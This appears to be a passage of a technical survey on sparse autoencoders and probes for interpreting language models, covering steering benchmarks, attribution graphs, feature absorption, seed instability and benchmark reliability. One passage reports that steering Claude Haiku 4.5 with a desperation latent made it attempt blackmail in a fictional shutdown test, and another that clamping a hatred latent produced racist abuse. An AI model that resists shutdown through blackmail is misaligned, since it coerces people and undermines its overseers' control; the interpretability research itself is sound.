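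Another latent is active on functions that add numbers, including functions that only call another function to do the adding. The team clamped it to five times its maximum activation while Claude read a function that multiplies 1 by 2. Claude answered 3 and said that the function returns the sum of its arguments. The latent evidently influences which operation Claude attributes to the function, and doesn't just make Claude talk about addition.

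Strong clamping can also make a model behave in ways its developers trained it to avoid. Clamping a latent for hatred and slurs to twenty times its maximum activation made Claude alternate between racist abuse and condemning itself for it. The team pointed out that this does not mean Claude would write such things in normal operation.

### Steering with simpler directions

As a practical tool for changing a model's behaviour, an SAE has to compete with methods that don't need a dictionary. The simplest is the difference of means. A researcher collects activations from texts with and without a concept, averages each group, and uses the difference between the averages as the steering direction.

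*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared such methods on two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The 500 concepts per layer came from the published labels of Gemma Scope latents. Each method had to make the model include a concept in its answers to ordinary instructions. A judge model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, so an incoherent answer scored 0 even if it was full of the concept.

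A single SAE latent averaged 0.165, compared with 0.239 for a difference of means and 0.894 for a prompt that another language model had written for the concept. Stronger steering always made the answers less relevant to the instruction. The SAE was at a disadvantage because the other steering methods learned from 144 labelled examples per concept, but using the same examples to choose a better latent did not help, and the average was 0.157. Wu and colleagues thought the SAE's low scores were partly due to poor automatic labels, many of which described individual words and missed more abstract meanings.

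In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) tested steering with better labels for the latents. They matched latents in Gemma 2 9B to tags that users had given their posts on Stack Exchange, such as "baseball", and kept only the best matches. With several sets of tags, SAE steering came close to AxBench's score for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute, but remained below prompting. They also chose a separate steering strength for each latent and presented this as a departure from AxBench, although Wu and colleagues also describe choosing a separate strength for each concept.

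Their selection favoured concepts that the dictionary captures well, and the simpler labels also raised the score for prompting. The result is good evidence that a well-chosen latent can steer a model, but an SAE may not have a good latent for every concept a user needs. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "controlled damage" and consider it more useful for research than for products.

In *CLaS-Bench*, Gurgurov, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2026) tried to control which language Llama 3.1 8B answers in. They asked 70 questions in each of 32 languages and steered the answers towards each language in turn. The score was the harmonic mean of how often the answers were in the right language and how relevant they were. To steer with the SAE, they edited its latents using a difference of means calculated on those latents, then decoded the result and added the SAE's reconstruction error back.

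| Steering method | AxBench (0 to 2) | CLaS-Bench (0 to 100) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | 0.894 | 67.7 |
| Fine-tuning (LoRA) | 0.615 | not tested |
| Difference of means, original activations | 0.239 | 84.5 |
| Language-specific neurons | not tested | 80.1 |
| SAE | 0.165 | 42.3 |
| Linear probe's direction | 0.098 | 48.6 |

The difference of means beat the SAE on both benchmarks, but it beat prompting only on CLaS-Bench. Its prompts were short fixed instructions such as "Respond in German", and they sometimes failed badly. When the target was English, prompting scored 7.1 and the difference of means scored 95.9. Prompting did better for Tibetan, scoring 33.5 against 8.5.

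Lamsiyah and colleagues give several reasons not to attribute the gap between 84.5 and 42.3 to the use of an SAE. Public SAEs existed for only five of the model's layers, so the SAE method had fewer layers to choose from, and the two scores come from edits at different layers (25 for the SAE and 20 for the original activations). The paper also gives conflicting values, 5 and 15, for the best strength of the SAE edit. Finally, the edit adds the reconstruction error back, so the SAE's low score can't come simply from replacing the activation with a poor reconstruction.

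Reconstruction error could still matter in a less direct way. Averaging and decoding are both linear, so decoding the difference between the mean latents for Japanese and English gives

(difference between the mean activations) − (difference between the mean errors).

If the dictionary consistently misses part of what distinguishes Japanese from English, the steering direction lacks that part, even though the edit restores each token's own error. This fits Gurgurov and colleagues' suggestion that the SAE reconstructs some languages poorly or was trained on too little text in them. Testing this explanation would require comparing the two directions at the same layer and with pushes of the same length.

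### Predicting which latents will steer

Goel, Kauvar and Turner looked for a way to predict which of their two "green" latents would change the answer. They examined the later latents that each one connects to, ranking the connections by weight and by how often the connected latents are active together. The latent that had no effect connects mainly to latents for the hexadecimal colour codes used in web pages. The one that changed the answer connects to latents for colour names in several languages, including a latent that makes the model write "green".

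This suggested a question where the apparently unused latent should matter. When the researchers asked for the hexadecimal value of green, inhibiting that latent changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue. An ablation that has no effect on one prompt therefore does not show that the model never uses the latent.

They then assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking latents. In each group, only one latent changed the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the latents in each group by how likely they were to have this effect. A score of 0 means that it always ranked the right latent first, and random ordering would average 0.5. It scored 0.457 when it saw only the texts that activate each latent, 0.446 when it also saw the words each latent promotes, and 0.381 when it saw the texts and the connections. With all three kinds of information, it scored 0.355.

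Activating texts, the usual basis for labels, were therefore barely better than chance for identifying the latent that steers. The researchers deliberately made the groups hard by picking latents that looked alike, and there were only ten groups. Anthropic asks readers to treat these results as preliminary.

The same problem arises with latents that might matter for safety. The researchers found several latents related to desperation and tested them in a fictional scenario in which Claude Haiku 4.5 learns that someone plans to shut it down and has the opportunity to blackmail them. Haiku normally recognises the scenario as a test and refuses to take part. Steering with one latent, whose connections were related to acting on desperation, made Haiku attempt blackmail. Steering with the others, which connected to latents for discussing desperation, did not.

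### A successful edit through an unused route

Even when an edit changes the output as predicted, the unedited model may produce that output in another way. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) demonstrated this for activation patching, which copies part of an activation from one run of the model into another. Lamsiyah and colleagues give a version with three numbers.

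Let the activation be (*i*, *d*, *u*) and the model's output be *d* + *u*. Input A has the activation (2, 0, 1) and output 1, and input B has (0, 0, 0) and output 0. The entry *i* differs between the inputs but does not affect the output. The entry *d* could affect the output, but it is dormant, meaning that it is zero on both inputs. The model uses *u*, which accounts for the difference in output.

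Suppose a researcher studies the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. It separates the two inputs because A has the value √2 along it and B has 0. Copying this value from A to B turns B's activation into (1, 1, 0), and the output changes from 0 to 1, as if the model had received A. But *u* is still 0. The edit moved information from the ignored entry into the dormant one, and the dormant entry changed the output.

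Ablation is just as misleading here. Removing the same direction from A's activation leaves (1, −1, 1) and lowers the output from 1 to 0. A latent with this direction would therefore respond to the right input, produce the right output when turned on, and remove that output when turned off, even though it contains no part of *u*.

Testing the parts separately exposes the problem. Copying only *i* or only *d* from A to B leaves B's output at 0, whereas copying only *u* raises it to 1. Both edits along *u* also push *d* to values it never takes on the two inputs, which is another warning sign. The example proves that such cases are possible, but not that they are common among SAE latents. Makelov and colleagues concluded that patching remains useful but that researchers need further evidence before claiming to have found the model's own mechanism.

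### Attribution graphs

To explain how a model reaches an answer, researchers need to know which latents affect which others. Samuel Marks and colleagues built sparse feature circuits, which connect SAE latents and reconstruction errors in a graph, and tested the effects of both on tasks such as subject–verb agreement. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) developed attribution graphs, which trace a model's answer to a single prompt through the latents of a cross-layer transcoder.

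They first replace the outputs of the model's MLP blocks with the transcoder's predictions. For a given prompt, they then add back the prediction errors and hold the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, at the values they had in the original model. They fix the scaling factors that the model uses to normalise its activations in the same way. The result reproduces the original output exactly, and the direct effect of one latent on a later one is a simple product:

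effect = (value of the earlier latent) × (weight of the connection).

Suppose one latent has the value 3 and connects to a later latent with weight 0.5, and another has the value 2 and connects to the same later latent with weight −0.25. They contribute 1.5 and −0.5, so the later latent receives 1.0 in total and becomes active if this exceeds its threshold. Multiplying such effects along each path and adding the results across paths gives an estimate of each latent's influence on the answer.

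Ameisen and colleagues gave an 18-layer model the beginning of an invented acronym, "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and the model completed it with "DAG". Three main paths lead to this answer. Latents for "Digital" activate latents that promote an answer starting with D, and latents for "Analytics" and "Group" do the same for A in the middle and G at the end. These latents help activate others that promote "DAG" as a whole. Other latents indicate that the text is in an acronym and that the N is already written.

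The graphs leave out a lot. When the team replaced the MLP outputs with the transcoder's predictions, without adding back the errors, the most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts. These prompts were fairly hard, since the team used only ones that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. A full graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt, so the team removes the least influential parts. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes, including latents, and reduces the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by 20%. Hundreds of nodes can still remain, and the team produced the simple account of the acronym by grouping similar latents by hand.

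The errors also appear as nodes in the graph, but nothing leads into them, so a path that reaches one can't be traced further back. Because the attention patterns are fixed, a graph can show information moving from "Digital" to the end of the prompt but not why the model attended to "Digital". The word "National" has little influence in the acronym graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly through attention. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, later added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs. ACC++, from *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, is another method for finding the causes of attention, and it doesn't need a replacement model or patching.

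Researchers outside Anthropic can now make these graphs for popular open models with the software in Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), and Anthropic's researchers have used the graphs in auditing a model. These uses depend on whether the graph follows the original model's mechanism. Adding back the errors guarantees an exact match in output, so the match is not evidence that it does.

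Ameisen and colleagues therefore edited latents in the original model and compared the resulting changes with the graph's predictions. The two generally agreed qualitatively, with some deviations. They checked the latents along the path as well as the final answer, which helps with the problem Makelov and colleagues raised. For example, inhibiting the "Digital" latents should weaken the latents that promote an initial D. If the answer changed but those latents didn't, the edit would have worked through some other route.

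## Checking that the features belong to the model

The tests so far, including the edits, use one trained dictionary. A researcher who labels a latent, edits it and sees the expected change has learned what that direction can do in the model, but not whether another training run would have produced the same latent or whether a dictionary made partly of random numbers would have passed the same tests. A careful researcher therefore looks for gaps in the dictionary, trains others with different initializations and sizes, tries the method on data with known features, and then repeats the evaluation on dictionaries made partly of random numbers.

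### Splitting and absorption

Splitting means that several latents share one concept. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B with one latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for those that start with a capital "L". This does little harm as long as the researcher finds both latents.

Absorption is harder to notice. A specific latent activates in place of a general one on some of the inputs the general one should detect. In another Gemma dictionary, latent 6510 seems to detect tokens that start with S. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its activations that are correct with the share of S-tokens it detects, is 0.81. But it is inactive on "short", even though the model can spell the word and a linear probe detects the initial S in the activation.

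Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", supplies that information instead. Its direction overlaps only slightly with the probe's (a cosine of 0.12, about a fifth of that for the main latent, 6510). But on "short" it activates about five times as strongly as latent 6510 usually does, so it contributes about as much. Ablating latent 1085 had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. When the team removed the probe's direction from latent 1085 before ablating it, the ablation had no significant effect.

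A researcher who looked only at latent 6510 would therefore be misled about "short", though the mistake is obvious in a spelling task. A latent labelled "deception" could be inactive on one common kind of lie for the same reason, and the researcher would have no reference like a dictionary to check it against.

Absorption is driven by the sparsity it saves. Let *s* be the direction for "starts with S" and *t* the direction for "short", perpendicular and each of length 1, so that the activation on "short" is *s* + *t*. Two separate latents rebuild this activation exactly, each at size 1. A single latent with the direction (*s* + *t*)/√2 also rebuilds it exactly, at size 1.41, which halves the number of active latents and lowers the L1 sum from 2 to 1.41. Chanin and colleagues trained a toy SAE with four features and found that it recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption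 appeared when one feature could occur only together with another.

They found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in wider and sparser dictionaries. Their measure counts a token only if the probe classifies it correctly, all the general latents are inactive, and one other latent has a clearly larger ablation effect than the rest. It misses cases where a general latent is only weakened or where several latents share the absorbed part. The measure also requires labelled examples, so it can't detect absorption in a concept nobody thought to test.

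### Training again from another random start

A number called the seed determines the random weights an SAE starts from. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two dictionaries of 32,768 latents for Pythia-160M on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. They paired the latents across the two dictionaries to make the pairs as similar as possible, once by encoder row and once by decoder direction. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each pairing. Only 42% of latents were shared, and only 30% were in a dictionary of 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B. With nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

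Latents that don't recur in another training run can still have good descriptions. One responds to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations. Its description scored 0.865 on a detection test, although its similarity to its partner in the second dictionary was only 0.10. Shared latents score higher on average, but a good description is weak evidence that another run would find the same latent.

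The amount of disagreement depends on the training settings. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap when dictionaries were wider or more latents were active at once, and more overlap after longer training. The L1 design was more consistent than TopK. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026), 64% of TopK latents for Pythia-70M recurred in each of two other runs at *k* = 64, compared with 56% at *k* = 128 and 3% at *k* = 256. Most latents in the *k* = 256 dictionary were almost never active, but even among the rest only about 16% recurred.

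In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries for GPT-2. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most latents were stable and reappeared almost every time, while a smaller, unstable group almost never did. Descriptions of the unstable latents mentioned substrings 39% of the time, against 11% for the stable ones, whose descriptions more often concerned phrases. Unstable latents are also active less often, so the team removed four times as many of them as stable latents when comparing the effects of removal. Removing the unstable latents still harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less.

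Together, though, the unstable latents cover much the same region of activation space in every run. Suppose one run learns the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another learns three directions that span the same space, including (0.58, 0.58, 0.58). This direction has a cosine of only 0.58 with each of the first run's directions, so it matches none of them. In such a case, the region reflects something in the activations, but the seed determines which axes the run learns within it.

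Delisle and Tan report a result that seems to conflict with this. In five models with strong massive activations, about 44 to 48 of the 50 most important latents failed to recur, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 randomly chosen latents. The exception concerns only the very top of the ranking, where the latents that jointly rebuild the dominant direction are concentrated. Unfortunately, researchers usually look there first. Across the whole dictionary, importance and recurrence had a weak positive correlation.

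Training several dictionaries takes a lot of compute, so Lim and colleagues tried to predict from a single run which latents would recur in others. They trained a classifier on six simple statistics, such as how often a latent is active. Given one stable and one unstable latent, the classifier ranked the stable one higher 87% of the time, against 61% for activation frequency alone. The best single statistic was crowding, a latent's average cosine with its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. More crowded latents tended to be more stable, which was the opposite of what they had expected. A classifier trained on Pythia-70M also worked on larger Pythia models, but on GPT-2 it did worse than chance until they rescaled the statistics.

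Recurrence does not make a latent correct. Absorption, for example, lowers the training loss whatever the seed, so it can recur too.

### Changing the size of the dictionary

If SAEs found the model's true list of features, a larger dictionary should keep the latents of a smaller one and add the missing features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) say that such a list would have to be unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no entry breaks down into smaller ones.

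One test of completeness moved latents between GPT-2 dictionaries of different sizes, from 768 to 98,304 latents. Adding some latents from a larger dictionary to a smaller one lowered the reconstruction error, because the smaller one lacked their information. Adding others raised the error, because the smaller dictionary already covered their information and the combined dictionary counted it twice. Replacing the smaller dictionary's corresponding latents with these, instead of adding them, avoided the double counting. So small dictionaries do leave information out, but some of a larger dictionary's latents represent the same information in a different way.

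A larger dictionary can learn worse features than a smaller one. For example, if the data contains three shapes in three colours, a dictionary with six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, can describe any coloured shape with two active latents. A dictionary with nine latents can have one for each combination, such as "blue square", and needs only one active latent. The larger dictionary is sparser, but it has no latent for blue.

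Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations in real dictionaries by training a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. It split a latent for Einstein into parts that include "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". This is good evidence that the latent has internal structure, but weaker evidence that the parts are the model's basic units, because a meta-SAE has its own sparsity constraint and could combine or split concepts for the same reasons as any other SAE.

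These results make it hard to treat any one dictionary as the correct list of features. Such a list could still exist, because a flawed method would give varying answers even if the model had definite features. Leask and colleagues say they are uncertain whether canonical units exist, and recommend choosing the dictionary size that suits the task. Paulo and Belrose similarly describe a dictionary as a useful way of dividing up activation space. A count of "the features in the model" therefore means little without the dictionary's width, sparsity and training run. The claim that a model represents Einstein in some way is much safer, since it doesn't depend on how a particular dictionary divides that concept into features.

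### Trying the method on known features

When two dictionaries conflict, researchers can tell which is closer to the truth on artificial data, where the true features are known, but not on a real model. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and built each activation from about 20 of them. They then trained four SAE designs, each with the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity.

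| Design | Variance explained, features equally common | Variance explained, frequencies vary | Features recovered, frequencies vary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TopK | not stated | 71% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | about 67% | 71% | 7% to 9% |

In the second setting, some features occurred in 6% of activations and others in only a few per million, which is closer to what researchers see in language models. All four designs recovered mainly the most common features. This partly explains how reconstruction can be so good when recovery is so poor. At these frequencies, the most common 7% of features account for about half of all feature occurrences, and the most common 9% for nearly 60%, so a dictionary that learns only those features already gets much of the way to a good reconstruction score.

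That shortcut isn't available in the first setting, because all features are equally common. Three designs still explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. With BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a latent with a cosine above 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9%, so the task was possible. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK's strict limit on every activation leaves less room for alternative solutions.

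It is unclear how far this carries over to language models, because the artificial features occurred independently, whereas real ones are correlated. The team also tested the same three designs on SynthSAEBench, an artificial benchmark with correlated features and hierarchies, and they again did worse than TopK. With 20 active latents, the average similarity between true and learned directions was 0.31 to 0.44 for the three designs and 0.64 for TopK. But *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reports 0.56 to 0.79 on a version of the same benchmark, using its recommended training settings, for a set of dictionaries that included these three designs. The two similarity measures differ somewhat, but I think the gap suggests that training settings explain part of the failure.

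The choice of coordinates also affects which features are found. Xiao and Wilson (2026), in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, built artificial activations from 16 directions in eight dimensions and stretched some axes up to 100 times more than others. Stretching an axis 100-fold loses no information, but the squared error then counts mistakes along it 10,000 times as heavily. Undoing the stretching before training raised the similarity between true and learned directions from 0.50 to 0.84 when the features were sparse in the original coordinates, but lowered it from 0.84 to 0.48 when they were sparse in the stretched ones. For a language model, nobody knows in advance which coordinates suit the features.

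### Dictionaries with random parts

The true features in real activations are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues tested how much worse a dictionary does when its learning is restricted. They trained ordinary SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B alongside three restricted versions. The first keeps its decoder directions fixed at random values. The second can adjust its decoder directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The third has a fixed random encoder, which largely determines when each latent is active, and learns only the thresholds and the decoder.

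They compared all four on two tests besides reconstruction and descriptions. In the probing test, a classifier uses a single latent to detect a concept such as a profession or a language, and guessing scores 0.5. The editing test, RAVEL, replaces some of the latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". After a good edit, the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the city's language. The table gives the results for BatchTopK at the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, with 160 active latents.

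| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The version kept near its random start scored 0.88 on descriptions, and the fully trained SAE scored 0.90. The paper's summary also gives baseline scores of 0.69 for probing and 0.73 for editing, where the trained SAE scored 0.72 on both. These two baseline scores come from different dictionaries. The probing score is from the random decoder, which falls well behind the trained SAE at editing, and the editing score is from the version kept near its random start, which falls well behind at probing.

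The two versions with a restricted decoder are also only partly random. Both have a fully trained encoder, which determines when a latent is active. A description score tests only when a latent is active, so a high score here doesn't mean that random latents are interpretable. With a random encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. The directions in the table's random decoder were also chosen to match the spread of real activations. And a cosine limit of 0.8 leaves each direction a good deal of freedom. A direction can stay that close to its start and still reach a cosine of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to the start, while two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. However, tightening the limit to 0.95 lowered the editing score only to 0.68, which weakens this last objection.

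Fully trained dictionaries still have an advantage. They explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better at probing in 21 and at editing in 20. With only three seeds per dictionary, the nonsignificant results are weak evidence of no difference. When the classifier could use five latents instead of one, the fully trained dictionaries beat the best handicapped version by 3 to 8 percentage points.

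A random baseline can show that a score is too easy to reach. If a dictionary with random directions gets 0.69 at probing, then a trained dictionary's 0.72 is weak evidence that the learned directions are the model's own. This doesn't show that the trained latents are meaningless, because two dictionaries can reach the same score in different ways. Korznikov and colleagues present their result as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on SAEs. They recommend that anyone proposing a new design also train the three handicapped versions and report the gap on each test separately.

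### Dictionaries for untrained models

A further check randomises the language model instead of the SAE. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. The copies had learned nothing about language, so a test of learned features should give them low scores. In many settings, particularly with the larger models, SAE latents from the random copies received description scores similar to those from the trained models. Reconstruction scores were often similar too.

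The likely reason is that even a random network gives the same token a similar activation each time, so a latent can pick out that token and a language model can describe the latent accurately. In a control where every occurrence of a token received fresh random noise, the description scores fell to about chance.

Training did make a difference that did not show up in these scores. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity spreads over different tokens. In trained models the spread grew in later layers, which would be expected if those latents respond to more abstract properties, whereas in random models most latents stayed tied to one or a few tokens. A researcher can use this to choose which latents most deserve comparison with an untrained model. A latent accurately labeled "the word 'however'" would be unremarkable in an untrained model, but a latent that responds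 to the same idea in many different wordings would be harder to explain without training.

A random network still computes something, and an SAE may describe that computation correctly. The experiment shows that a high description score doesn't establish that the model learned the feature in training.

### Which benchmark scores to trust

Many of these comparisons involve differences of a few hundredths, so the tests need checking. Chanin, who also led the work on absorption, audited six tests from SAEBench, the standard collection for comparing SAEs. He ran each test five times on the same dictionary with different seeds, then used the spread in scores to calculate how far apart two single scores must be for the difference to be reliable.

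| Test | What it measures | Smallest reliable difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse probing | how well one latent detects a concept, on 5 datasets | 0.035 |
| sae-probes | the same, on 113 datasets | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretation | how well a description predicts where a latent is active | 0.016 |
| RAVEL | whether an edit changes one fact and leaves related facts alone | 0.004 |
| Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) | whether ablating 10 latents removes a bias from a classifier | 0.031 |
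| Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) | whether ablating 50 latents harms the classifier for one class more than the others | 0.083 |

The TPP figure is especially bad because the average score was only 0.094. The random decoder's probing score was 0.03 below the trained dictionary's. That is less than the 0.035 needed to separate two single runs, so this test could hardly have distinguished the two.

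A repeatable test can still measure the wrong thing. Chanin therefore tracked scores during dictionary training, when a sensible score should rise, and compared scores with the true features on artificial data. SCR and TPP failed both checks. With 500 ablated latents, both scores fell as training went on. On the artificial data, TPP with 10 ablated latents had almost no correlation with how well a dictionary recovered the true features. On SCR, a perfect dictionary built from the true features scored lower than 11 of 35 trained ones. Chanin advises against using either test.

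He found sae-probes the most reliable, which he attributes to its many datasets and more careful fitting of the classifiers. Ordinary sparse probing tracked true recovery reasonably well on the artificial data, though nearly every dictionary got an almost perfect score on the easier tasks. Automated interpretation and RAVEL need real language, so he could not test them on the artificial data.

Even the better tests are poor at detecting small improvements. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design from three seeds each and computed 34 scores. Only seven scores could distinguish differences between the variants from chance, and four of those measured reconstruction. Researchers who compare one run of each variant may therefore choose one that had a lucky seed. The audit of training and small differences used only Gemma 2 2B, so other models could give somewhat different results.

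### Repairs since proposed

Matryoshka training is the best-known fix for absorption, but it was among the designs that recovered few features in the artificial tests, so fixing one fault evidently doesn't guarantee better features overall.

Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, instead change the training text. They replace 30% of the tokens at random with an ellipsis before running the language model, which breaks up combinations that usually occur together. For a Matryoshka dictionary on Gemma 2 2B with 20 active latents, this raised the absorption score from 90.8 to 94.6, where higher means less absorption. With 80 or 160 active latents, the score fell slightly. For Pythia-160M, it improved at every sparsity level, though explained variance fell slightly at the sparser ones. Some of the paper's other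 gains are on SCR and TPP, which are weak evidence given Chanin's audit.

To reduce instability, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates and initialized a new dictionary with those most likely to recur. After brief further training, this dictionary explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE and remained competitive on SAEBench. At least for GPT-2, then, stability can be improved with little loss in reconstruction. The further training shifted some latents back towards less reproducible directions, which suggests that these directions help with reconstruction and are not just noise. The remedies that Delisle and Tan tested for massive activations help mainly with the most important latents. Even with their bypass, only 44% to 68% of all latents in the dictionary recurred.

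## Comparing features with ordinary probes

A dictionary with unstable or partly absorbed latents could still be useful if it did some practical job better than simpler tools. Suppose a company wants to detect harmful requests to its model and already has a few thousand requests labelled harmful or harmless. It can search a dictionary for latents that are active on the harmful requests, or train a linear probe, a simple classifier that works on the raw activations. For Pythia-1.4B, a linear probe has 2,049 numbers to learn, while even the student's small SAE has about 34 million.

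### How a linear probe works

A linear probe computes a weighted sum of an activation's entries and classifies a concept as present if the sum is above a threshold. The weights define a direction in activation space. Researchers usually choose the weights by difference of means or logistic regression, and the two methods can give quite different directions.

Suppose each activation has two entries. Writing in French adds (2, 0) to the activation, and writing formally adds (4, 4). A researcher has four labelled texts and wants to detect French.

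| Text | Activation | Difference of means: score (threshold 6) | Logistic regression: probability of French |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Informal French | (2, 0) | 4 (wrong) | 0.95 |
| Formal French | (6, 4) | 12 (right) | 0.95 |
| Informal English | (0, 0) | 0 (right) | 0.05 |
| Formal English | (4, 4) | 8 (wrong) | 0.05 |

The average activation is (4, 2) for French and (2, 2) for English, so the difference of means is (2, 0), which is what French adds. Using 2 and 0 as the probe's weights gives the scores in the table. The threshold is halfway between the two groups' average scores. The probe gets two texts wrong because formality also raises the first entry.

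Logistic regression adjusts the weights to fit the labels. It turns a score *s* into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)), and training lowers the loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. With weights of 1 and −1 and a constant of −1, both French texts score 1 and both English texts score −1. The correct label then gets a probability of 0.73, for a loss of 0.31. Tripling all three numbers raises the probability to 0.95 and lowers the loss to 0.05. The weights could keep growing this way without limit, so researchers usually penalize their size.

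This probe classifies every text correctly because formality raises both entries equally and cancels out. But its direction, (1, −1), equals the French direction minus a quarter of the formality direction, so steering along it would also make the text less formal. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) describes this weakness of logistic regression. Its difference-of-means probes were about as accurate as logistic regression on true and false statements, and their directions influenced the model's outputs more. In *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), logistic regression was among the most accurate probes for the same kind of task, and the difference of means did reasonably well. Logistic regression is therefore a sensible default for detection. The difference of means is a sensible default for steering, where it also scored higher than a probe's direction on AxBench.

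Most of the comparisons between probes and SAEs use a score called AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. In the example, logistic regression has an AUC of 1. The difference of means has 0.75, because it ranks the French text higher in three of the four possible pairs.

### Probing with a few neurons or latents

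A sparse probe is a linear probe that uses at most *k* entries of its input. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) used sparse probes to find where more than 100 properties are represented in the neurons of seven Pythia models. In early layers, they found compound words such as "social security" spread over several polysemantic neurons. In middle layers, single neurons seemed to be dedicated to broader properties, such as a text being Python code.

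Choosing the entries is the hard part. There are about 10¹⁹ ways to pick five latents out of 16,384, so researchers usually rank them by a simple measure, such as the difference in average activation between positive and negative examples, and then fit logistic regression to the top *k*. The raw entries of the residual stream are poor candidates because there is no reason to expect them to be individually meaningful, but a dictionary's latents might be.

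The choice of negative examples can change what any probe detects. In an example from Gurnee and colleagues, a probe for politicians can succeed by detecting anything political if the negatives are names of other people, or by detecting people if the negatives are random words. Precision and recall help diagnose such mismatches. For instance, a neuron active only on French nouns would have high precision but low recall as a detector of French.

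### What a probe shows about the model

An accurate probe shows that a property can be read from the activations, but the probe may be computing much of that property itself. If an activation preserves all the information in the text, a powerful enough classifier with enough examples can learn any property of the text from it.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed testing a probe by its selectivity, which is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on a control task. In the real task, their probes used activations from the language model ELMo to label words with 45 grammatical tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so a probe has to recognise each word and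 memorise its tag.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network was barely more accurate than the linear probe on the real tags but far better at memorising random ones. This is a good reason to prefer linear probes when the aim is to learn about the model.

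Selectivity also depends on the activations being probed. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random tags fell substantially when the activations came from a model with random weights. Evidently, some activations make words easier to identify than others do. Hewitt and Liang saw a related effect within ELMo, where the first layer gave slightly better accuracy on real tags but the second gave higher selectivity. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike language, since a lookup table of the training words solves it with no learned parameters. Barez and colleagues take low selectivity to mean only that one can't tell whether the probe relied on the relevant structure or on something spurious.

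None of these controls tests whether the model uses the property. Testing that requires editing the activations. This may not matter to the company trying to detect harmful requests, because a detector can work even if the model ignores the information the detector relies on. It matters more that the detector keeps working when the requests change.

### A comparison on 113 datasets

An SAE computes its latents from the activation, so they can't contain more information about a concept than the activation does. They could still help a probe by making the right pattern easier to find. If one latent represents harmful requests, a probe that uses only that latent should need few examples and be unlikely to learn irrelevant patterns. Any advantage should therefore be largest when the training data is scarce or misleading.

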